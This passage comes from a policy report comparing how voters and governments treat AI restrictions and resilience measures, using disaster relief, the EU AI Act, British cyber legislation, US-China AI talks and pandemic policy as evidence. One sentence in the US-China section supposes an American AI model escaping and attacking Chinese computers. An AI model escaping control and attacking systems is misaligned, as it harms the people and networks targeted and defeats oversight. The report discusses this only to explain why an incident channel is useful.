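The closest evidence on how voters would treat resilience measures comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines vote counts from more than 3,000 counties in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness was money spent beforehand, for instance on flood control or emergency planning.

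They then tested whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more of either kind of spending in the previous three years. They controlled for the damage each county had suffered, its vote in the previous election, lasting differences between counties, and national swings in each election year. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect.

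Yet preparedness seemed to be an excellent investment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, counted as the three years before an election. A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending reduced it by about 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million.
2. That 1 percent rise cost about $6.7 million, so each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle.
3. The protection lasts but wears out. Allowing for 4 percent interest and 6 percent wear a year over the four years between elections, the benefit is worth about $5.00 today for the first cycle, $3.39 for the next, and so on. The total is about $15.

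The $15 estimate is imprecise, since statistical uncertainty in the first step alone gives the $7.37 figure a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also point out that this is an average return. If governments do the most urgent projects first, the next project will return less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

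Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable reward for collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending was also collective, so the data could not show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went directly to individuals.

This is a political problem for most AI resilience proposals, because early-warning networks, software patches and DNA screening protect the public without paying anyone directly. If voters respond to AI harms as they did to floods, a president would gain more votes by compensating the victims of a cyberattack than by preventing it.

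There are partial exceptions. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. The change in the Democratic vote between 1996 and 2000 was about 1.9 points more favourable in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways. Airport security was also well funded after the September 2001 attacks, and passengers see it whenever they fly.

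Interest in preparedness can also rise after a disaster and then fall quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain the drop.

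### Do voters dislike preparedness or just not notice it?

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* disputes the conclusion that voters care only about relief. It uses "prevention" for measures such as flood defences and warning systems, which count as resilience in this report. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 69 percent wanted the government to put these measures ahead of relief, and 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government agreed. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, gave similar results.

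The researchers also described hypothetical governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for preparedness or relief, while others had left spending alone. Raising spending on preparedness increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points with preparedness spending and 1.5 points with relief spending.

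These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters value preparedness but seldom hear about it. Respondents in the experiment knew exactly what each governor had done. In a real election, television crews film relief supplies arriving but rarely report on a levee that held. The experiment also left out party labels and opponents, so it shows what informed voters might reward under unusually simple conditions.

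Ballot measures are a more realistic test because voters decide on the preparedness proposal itself. Gilens and colleagues found eleven general-election measures on natural-disaster preparedness that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of such measures on all subjects over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73 percent. The record therefore supports the claim that preparedness measures are about as popular as others, but not that they are more popular.

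Politicians may contribute to the problem by misjudging what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise preparedness spending, so voters have less chance to reward it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short argues that officials are wrong to expect voters to punish such spending. That may encourage a cautious governor, but avoiding punishment is a weak incentive to put political effort into prevention.

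### Popular but blocked, unopposed but unrewarded

There is strong evidence that mandatory safety standards are popular but blocked. On 29 September 2026, Trump announced that industry leaders had agreed to police themselves. According to Claims Journal, the companies promised outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, but both were voluntary. The agreement fell well short of the mandatory standards that 86 percent of respondents supported in a Quinnipiac poll published the next day.

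The claim is weaker for a complete halt, which most people did not choose when a slowdown was also an option. It also applies mainly to legislation, since the executive branch imposed severe restrictions on Fable and Mythos without waiting for Congress. Low salience helps explain how legislation can fail despite such high support. A governor who removes a release ban may disappoint most voters but lose very few of their votes, while the affected companies will certainly remember the governor's decision.

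There is good but indirect evidence that voters give little credit for resilience. It comes from floods, storms and other natural disasters, and covers presidential elections only up to 2004. Voters might respond differently to a defence against AI-assisted hacking, especially after an attack had closed their own hospital. Hospitals and water utilities have also resisted security mandates, so "unopposed" better describes spending programmes, such as the federal cyber grants that lapsed without any campaign against them.

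The public already agrees with restrictions on AI companies, so supporters of restrictions need voters to care enough to punish politicians who block them. Supporters of resilience measures need voters to notice them. This is harder than with restrictions, which a president can sign in front of cameras, because work such as patching a water utility's software produces no visible change.

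## Is the pattern the same in Europe, Britain and international talks?

Limits on the most advanced AI models have stalled in Britain and in international talks, as they have in Congress. The European Union is the main exception, since its AI Act lets officials order a dangerous model off the market. The EU and Britain have also gone further than Congress in making companies harden their products and networks.

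### What the EU kept and what it delayed

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its parts were due to start at different times. In 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a wider campaign to simplify European regulation.

| Part of the AI Act | Main duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | No social scoring, emotion recognition at work or mass scraping of faces | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
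| General-purpose models | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk tests, safeguards, security and incident reports | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products, such as medical devices | The same | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

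The duties for general-purpose models are the closest European equivalent to the Californian and New York laws. The heaviest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties mostly concern oversight, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't include this power. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how willingly it will use them.

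The Omnibus, however, delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before companies would have had to comply with the rules for stand-alone systems. In a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council, which represents national governments, presented the delay as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The Omnibus also removed industrial machinery from the Act's direct scope.

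The delay was partly practical, because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready. But the costs of the two sets of rules also fell on different companies. Banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, whereas most of the leading general-purpose models come from a few American developers. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause on both sets. They got a delay only for the high-risk rules, as prediction 1 would suggest if foreign companies count for less than domestic ones.

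European governments have also protected their own developers. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. France was home to Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The final EU AI Act reserved its strictest duties for the largest models, which at the time were mainly American.

### Why the EU banned nudification apps

While postponing the broader rules, the EU added two prevention measures. One bans AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, and the other is a ban covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans apply to selling such systems, putting them into service and using them.

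The ban had an obvious focusing event. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children on the social network X. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations, said that nudification tools "impact real people, overwhelmingly women", as quoted by ComplexDiscovery. He called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

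The Omnibus was also a convenient bill to attach it to, because negotiators wanted to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August. Most legislation has no such deadline. They reached a deal on 7 May, and Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Supporters of unrelated measures in Washington similarly attach them to the annual defence bill.

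Congress targeted the images through the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a resilience measure, while the EU addressed the same harm by banning the tools that make them. Both measures passed easily, so the visibility of the victims seems to have mattered more than the kind of measure. The measures may also have passed easily because they cost industry little. Few respectable companies make money from tools that undress people in photographs, and a ban on a profitable general-purpose model would have met far more resistance, however visible its victims were.

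### A hardening law with large fines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a much more demanding resilience measure than anything Congress has passed for AI. It covers almost every product with software in it, from baby monitors to firewalls. Manufacturers must:

- design products securely and ship them without known exploitable flaws;
- provide security updates, usually for at least five years;
- warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

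Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the Commission proposed the law in September 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to €29 billion, about 2 percent of the affected industry's turnover. It expected fewer and milder security incidents to save companies €180–290 billion a year.

Industry objected more to the details than the principle. Siemens, Bosch, Ericsson and other manufacturers warned in November 2023 that a shortage of assessors could disrupt supply chains as Covid had. Open-source groups feared that volunteers would become liable for code they gave away. Security researchers disliked the 24-hour rule because a central list of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

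Legislators made concessions to each group. They lengthened the main transition period from two years to three and shortened the list of products needing stricter checks. They exempted non-commercial open-source software and gave foundations that support it lighter duties and no fines. Companies now send their warnings through national response teams, which can hold back sensitive details. Parliament then approved the law by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions.

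Prediction 1 was that costly security mandates would be about as hard to pass as equally costly restrictions on AI developers. The Cyber Resilience Act counts against a strong version of that prediction, since it imposed large costs on organised industries and still passed by a huge margin. But the concessions made it slow to take effect. The reporting duty began to apply on 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements will apply from 11 December 2027, more than five years after the proposal. That timetable is even slower than the one for the American DNA-screening mandate.

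Some European advisers want hardening partly because it could make restrictions unnecessary. In *AI Preparedness*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) recommends 20 policies, chosen from more than 40 using evaluators' scores for urgency, political tractability and other qualities. One is research into making AI models harder to misuse, which CFG expects to reduce "pressure for restrictive governance". This is a judgement rather than a measured effect, but it agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that neglecting resilience leads to harsher restrictions later.

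### Britain's missing AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers had not introduced a bill to create these rules by the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2026. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they were delaying the bill partly to align with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

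The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has done much better. It would extend existing security duties to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' computer systems, and require them to report serious incidents within 24 hours. The top fine would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the government's plans as a move towards a "more interventionist" approach.

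| British measure | Kind | Stage | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI bill | Oversight, possibly with prevention | Promised, but not introduced in the 2024–26 session | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Resilience | Advanced: reached the House of Lords in June 2026 | Regulators could charge the companies they supervise |
| AI Security Institute | Mainly oversight | Operating without a law of its own | About £66 million a year |
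| The institute's grants for systemic safety | Resilience | Funded | Up to £8.5 million in total |

The cyber bill still took longer than its supporters expected. In January, Comms Council UK expected it to become law by mid-year (*Cyber Security and Resilience Bill undergoes second reading*, 2026), but the House of Commons did not finish with it until 16 June. The main dispute recorded in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* was over whether to add to the bill. MPs voted 255 to 77 against an amendment requiring a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

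The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its budget is close to the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI, its American counterpart. The resilience grants, of up to £200,000 each, pay for research into protecting things like financial markets and public information from AI failures. They total £8.5 million, which would be about an eighth of the institute's annual budget even if it were all spent in one year. Britain has therefore spent far more on studying dangerous models than on AI-specific defences, although the cyber bill would make private companies pay for some of those defences.

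Britain held the first "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, but the Paris meeting in early 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about safety. Whittlestone cites this change as an example of how quickly political interest in AI safety can fade, and suggests crisis preparedness as something governments will want whatever they think of extreme risks. Britain's cyber bill fits that advice well because ministers can defend it without mentioning AI.

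### Red lines and incident channels

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to neither the red lines nor the ban. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) had written that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries might cooperate on a few of the worst dangers.

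Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held the first American–Chinese AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week and again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Proposal | Kind | Result | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Prevention | No agreement | No |
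| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | None of the three | Agreed in September | Yes, by both sides |
| Channel for AI incidents | Resilience | Agreed in September | Yes, by both sides |
| Sharing ways to test models before release | Oversight | US officials expected it | Only in a US official's prepared speech |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Limit on use | Agreed in November, according to the US | Not in China's official account |

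The written commitments are short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the dialogue and the incident channel in three sentences. The two governments also used different names for the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet that calls it "super intelligence" and says both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

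If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, for example, a prompt warning through an incident channel might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate. But the White House did not define what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

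Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models and on keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

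China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how such an agreement would work. In 2024, by contrast, both governments' published accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers far more military activity, but neither side could easily hold the other to it.

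Trump was less keen on limits. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already ruled out letting dialogue "drift toward global governance".

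All this supports prediction 2. Neither country accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and in the week of the Shenzhen summit the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. However, both countries accepted the channel easily because they gave up almost nothing, so their agreement is weak evidence for resilience. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability last. If so, the channel may matter more as a step towards later agreements.

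### Which patterns are American?

Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them. This rule cannot be the main reason why frontier restrictions fail. Britain has no equivalent, and its government had a large majority in the Commons, but ministers did not introduce their own AI bill. The main American bills were also still in committee in December, long before they would have needed 60 votes.

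Congress's procedures probably explain much of its failure to enact hardening mandates. The British government controls most of the Commons' timetable and carried its cyber bill over into a new session. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act was adopted even though a European election fell between Parliament's vote and the Council's final approval. By contrast, the DNA-screening bills in Congress, which also have broad support, will lapse in January because Congress did not get to them.

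Federalism changes the argument over who should regulate. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so companies accept new duties partly to avoid 27 sets of national rules. In Washington, Republicans first tried to override state AI laws without offering comparable federal ones. The Obernolte–Trahan draft came closer to the European bargain of new duties in exchange for uniform rules, but states already had AI laws that they stood to lose.

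No other country has campaign money on the American scale. A British party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend up to about £34 million on the 2024 general election, while AI super PACs alone spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026. Yet Britain's frontier AI bill stalled, and European companies got the high-risk rules postponed. Companies evidently don't need super PACs to weaken or delay a law if ministers already worry about investment.

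The location of AI developers may matter as much as any of these institutions. California has most of the leading AI companies, and its governor vetoed a release ban. Britain hopes to attract them and has put off its bill, while the EU has few of its own and gave its officials the power to recall a model. Three cases are too few to prove this, but France's defence of Mistral in 2023 suggests that the EU would have written a weaker law if more AI companies had been European.

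## What does pandemic policy show?

American presidents have found it easier to restrict dangerous research than to get Congress to pay for pandemic preparedness. Since COVID-19, Congress has turned down most of the preparedness money that President Biden requested and let the main preparedness law lapse. The executive branch stopped funding some experiments on pathogens in 2014 and again in 2025 without a vote in Congress. However, those restrictions covered only a few dozen projects, which the government was already funding.

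Preparing for outbreaks is a resilience measure. The closest equivalent to prevention is limiting gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. They do this to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, but an altered pathogen could escape the laboratory.

### The $65 billion plan

In September 2021 the Biden administration published *American Pandemic Preparedness* (White House, 2021), a plan to spend $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years. The largest share, $24.2 billion, was for vaccines. The goal was to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, and enough doses for the whole country within 130 days. Early-warning systems would get $3.1 billion.

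The economic case was strong. The plan put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, so one such pandemic every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. Spending $65.3 billion over seven years, or about $9.3 billion a year, would pay for itself if it reduced the expected damage by just over 1 percent. Even if such pandemics came only once a century, it would pay for itself by reducing the expected damage by 6 percent.

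The planners also addressed the problem in prediction 4, that successful preparation looks like waste. They rejected idle factories in favour of "hot" ones, which would make ordinary vaccines and perhaps cancer treatments until an emergency. Such a factory would employ people and make useful products every year, even without a pandemic.

Congress never funded the plan as a whole, and later requests fared no better:

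| Date | Proposal | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Preparedness in the first Build Back Better bill | $15.8 billion | Cut to $3 billion by November; the bill died in the Senate |
| March 2022 | More money for the COVID-19 response | $15 billion | Dropped from a $1.5 trillion spending package |
| March 2022 | Biden's fiscal 2023 budget | $88.2 billion over five years | Not enacted |
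| March 2023 | Biden's fiscal 2024 budget | $20 billion over five years | Not enacted |
| March 2024 | Increases in the fiscal 2024 spending bill | $65 million for developing vaccines and drugs; $15 million for the national stockpile | Enacted |

Before the plan came out, congressional Democrats were already considering removing $25 billion of the $30 billion Biden then wanted, as Common Dreams' *'Stunning': Democrats Considering Major Cuts to Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) reported in August. Figures in KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) show that preparedness then lost 81 percent of its money between the two versions of Build Back Better, while other public health spending, on things like clinics, nursing schools and medical residencies, lost 55 percent. This fits prediction 1, because the people who run a nursing school know what it stands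 to lose.

The remaining $3 billion depended on a bill that passed the House. According to Bloomberg Government's *Health Care Briefing*, the bill stalled in the Senate because Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, opposed it. Congress passed a smaller law in its place, the Inflation Reduction Act, which had no comparable preparedness fund.

Preparedness did have lobbyists. One group, Guarding Against Pandemics, wanted another $2.5 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop vaccines and drugs. "We're not asking for much", one of its allies says in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, and the sum was about 0.14 percent of the $1.75 trillion bill. But the group relied on money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in November 2022. The biotechnology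 industry also supports steady preparedness funding, which pays for some of its products. Under Prediction 1, we would expect a subsidy with such willing recipients to have more success.

### From panic to neglect

Public-health specialists say pandemic funding follows a cycle of panic and neglect. During an outbreak, Congress passes emergency bills, and agencies hire staff and sign contracts. When cases fall, Congress turns to other issues and does not replace the emergency money in the regular budget. The agencies then lose staff and suppliers and have to rebuild during the next outbreak.

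Reiling (2026), of the Global Health Technologies Coalition, a health research advocacy group, notes that money for drugs and vaccines against emerging diseases has come mainly from emergency bills after Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. This work has no dedicated budget, though BARDA and its partners think it needs $775 million. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Covid Response Shrinks as New Funding Stalls in Congress* reports that falling deaths in 2022 made it harder to persuade Congress to replenish the COVID-19 programmes.

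At first, neglect mostly meant stagnant funding. The CDC's core funding rose 9.3 percent in fiscal 2023 and fell 0.2 percent the next year, to about $9.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Deeper cuts followed in 2025, when the health department announced it would cut 10,000 jobs, tried to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants and wound down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest.

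Congress also let much of the legal basis for preparedness lapse. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 supports the national stockpile, BARDA and grants to hospitals and local health departments. Axios (2023) reported in January 2023 that members of the responsible committees considered its renewal "must-pass". But many of its provisions expired that September, and Congress has since extended some of them only for short periods.

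Few people opposed preparedness itself. The parties disagreed over how to deal with drug shortages, among other things, and Axios (2024) reported that repeated budget deadlines were getting in the way. In December 2024 negotiators put the renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) into a large spending package. They removed it, along with much else, after Trump's transition team complained about the package's size (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). Missing the deadline had no dramatic consequence because most of the programmes could continue without a current authorisation if Congress still funded them.

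Representatives Lori Trahan and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new renewal bill on 24 November 2026. Trahan warned that "we can't keep waiting for the next crisis to get ready" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). The bill has only a few weeks to pass before the current Congress ends.

Money that Congress has appropriated may not reach the programmes it was meant for. The medical charity Partners In Health found that, in April 2026, $2 billion of global health funding went into an account for closing the US Agency for International Development. Ebola spread rapidly in the Democratic Republic of Congo the following month, though the timing does not show that the transfer made the outbreak worse. Because appropriated money can be redirected in this way, the "funded" stage of adoption needs checking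 after the appropriation.

### The Pandemic Fund and the WHO agreement

International preparedness has also struggled to get funding. In 2022, the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including at least $10.5 billion in new international aid. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened that year to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. By 2024 it had raised around $2 billion, or roughly $1 billion a year, about a tenth of the new aid needed. Its grants also attract money from governments and development banks, so the total it adds to preparedness spending is somewhat larger than the amount it raises.

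The Biden administration's fiscal 2023 request included $4.5 billion to start the fund (White House, 2022), but when the fund opened, the United States had pledged only $450 million, a tenth of that.

WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. In committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement commits countries to plan for outbreaks, strengthen disease surveillance and improve laboratory safety, but it bans no research. It also explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

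The members deferred the hardest question, how to exchange access to pathogens for a share of the resulting medicines. Poorer countries did not want to hand over samples and genetic data, as some had in the past, and then be the last to get vaccines. Richer countries with large drug industries resisted binding obligations on their companies. The text sets a target for participating manufacturers to make 20 percent of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. But it leaves the contracts and conditions to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

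The vote is therefore weak evidence of how willing countries are to pay. They agreed fairly easily on general duties to prepare, but struggled to agree on the part that would cost particular companies money. The United States took no part in the final vote because Trump had begun withdrawing the country from the WHO in January.

### Pausing and banning dangerous research

The first American restriction followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. On 17 October 2014, the government paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers, though the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it "really excellent news". The pause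 halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, later let 10 of them continue.

The pause was meant to last until the government had a permanent policy, which took more than three years. Under the review process of December 2017, an agency considering an experiment likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen had to send it to a health department committee. The committee examined whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risk. Its advice was not binding, and it reviewed only the projects that funding agencies chose to refer, of which there were three by 2021.

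COVID-19 made the issue far more prominent and more partisan. Many congressional Republicans suspected that the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory with American funding. The Biden administration adopted broader rules in 2024, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes them as narrower than an earlier proposal. According to Zimmer and Anthes (2025), critics wanted an independent regulator.

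Those rules never took effect. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed officials to end federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight. It also directed them to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready, which was due within 120 days. A scientist or university that broke the order's rules could lose current funding immediately and be ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years.

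In June 2025 the NIH began terminating foreign projects that involved dangerous gain-of-function research and suspending domestic ones. The permanent policy came in July 2026, more than ten months late, and banned federal support for such research outright. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) extended the existing pauses until the agency issued detailed guidance, due in November.

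The suspension affected about 40 projects. Around half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The new policy also bars federal money for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Nobody has made such a microbe, so the ban threatens few existing careers, which is an argument for restricting a capability early.

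### Who supported the restrictions

Lipsitch has long wanted tighter controls and cautiously supported the 2025 order. But in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he warns that officials could apply the 2026 policy in ways "from too permissive to too restrictive". The Nuclear Threat Initiative took a similar position in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. It welcomed protection against misuse but worried about the effect on research that helps the country prepare.

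Microbiologists led the opposition. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology sent the NIH a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting to the suspension of dozens of grants (ASM (2025)). Its main argument was that the suspensions held back treatments and diagnostic tests, leaving the country more vulnerable to disease. This objection is strongest for projects like the tuberculosis studies, where the danger of a pandemic is small. It is weaker for an experiment that deliberately makes a flu virus more contagious, because an accident could cause the kind of outbreak the research was meant to help stop.

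The NIH could easily enforce the order by cutting off funding, but finding all the relevant projects was harder. Four months after the order, Reason (2025) reported signs that the agency was still funding risky virology.

### Is preparedness the easier sell?

The American record supports prediction 3 and contradicts the claim that preparedness is politically easier than prevention, at least when preparedness needs funding. A president could stop the research by controlling grants, whereas preparedness needed Congress to agree on large sums and then renew them.

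Executive Order 14292 allows a closer comparison because it also gave officials 90 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders. The same president backed both tasks, and grant holders faced the same penalties under both. Both ran late, the screening policy by about fifteen months. But officials could suspend research while they argued over the final wording of the research policy, whereas they had no equivalent way to start screening before writing the rules.

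Blame also seems to have lasted longer than fear. By 2022 fear of the pandemic was no longer enough to get Congress to spend on preparedness, but in 2025 suspicion of a laboratory leak was still strong enough to support a new restriction. At the signing, the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the public could now say "no, don't take this risk". That fits prediction 6, that people prefer to put the burden on whoever creates a risk.

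The comparison is unfair to preparedness in one way, because Biden asked for up to $88.2 billion, while suspending 40 grants cost the Treasury nothing. Preparedness also still receives billions of dollars every year, even though its supporters have lost most of their campaigns for more. A national ban on gain-of-function research that included private laboratories would be a fairer test of restriction, but no president has imposed one. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, with a legislative proposal if existing powers fell short. More than a year later, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the new policy left the matter to a working group.

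### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most AI development would fall into that gap. Private investors and customers pay for the leading models, so a president cannot pause their development by withholding grants. Losing federal contracts would hurt a large AI company but would not end its research, whereas losing an NIH grant can close a laboratory.

The opponents differ too. Few businesses have a stake in gain-of-function research. The scientists who objected to restrictions wrote letters and gave expert testimony, but they had no super PACs like those that AI executives and investors fund. The United States also had less to lose to foreign rivals. It restrained its own virologists twice without waiting for China, contrary to prediction 2, probably because few people expected such experiments to bring a large economic or military advantage.

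The comparison is much closer for preparedness. Both the 2021 plan and the Institute for Progress's proposals for AI include early-warning networks, stockpiles and standby vaccine factories, which would depend on the same agencies and congressional committees. These measures did not get lasting funding even after COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. Supporters who now cite the risk of an AI-assisted outbreak are asking Congress to fund similar programmes because of something that has not yet happened.

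## What does cybersecurity policy show?

Pandemic preparedness failed mainly because Congress would not keep paying for it. In cybersecurity, companies and local utilities own most of the vulnerable systems, so the argument has usually been over whether the government can make them pay for better security. Congress has passed legal protections for companies that share security information, but proposals to make companies improve their security have stalled or taken years. The government has also tried to restrict dangerous security tools, but mostly retreated because defenders needed them too.

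| Hardening measure | Who would have paid | Who stopped or delayed it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Owners of critical infrastructure, such as pipelines | The US Chamber of Commerce and most Senate Republicans | Failed two Senate votes |
| Information-sharing law, 2015 | Only companies that chose to take part | Senator Rand Paul, who has blocked a long renewal | In force until 11 December |
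| Incident-reporting law, 2022 | About 316,000 organisations | Slow rule-writing and industry objections | Enacted, but the main duty has not started |
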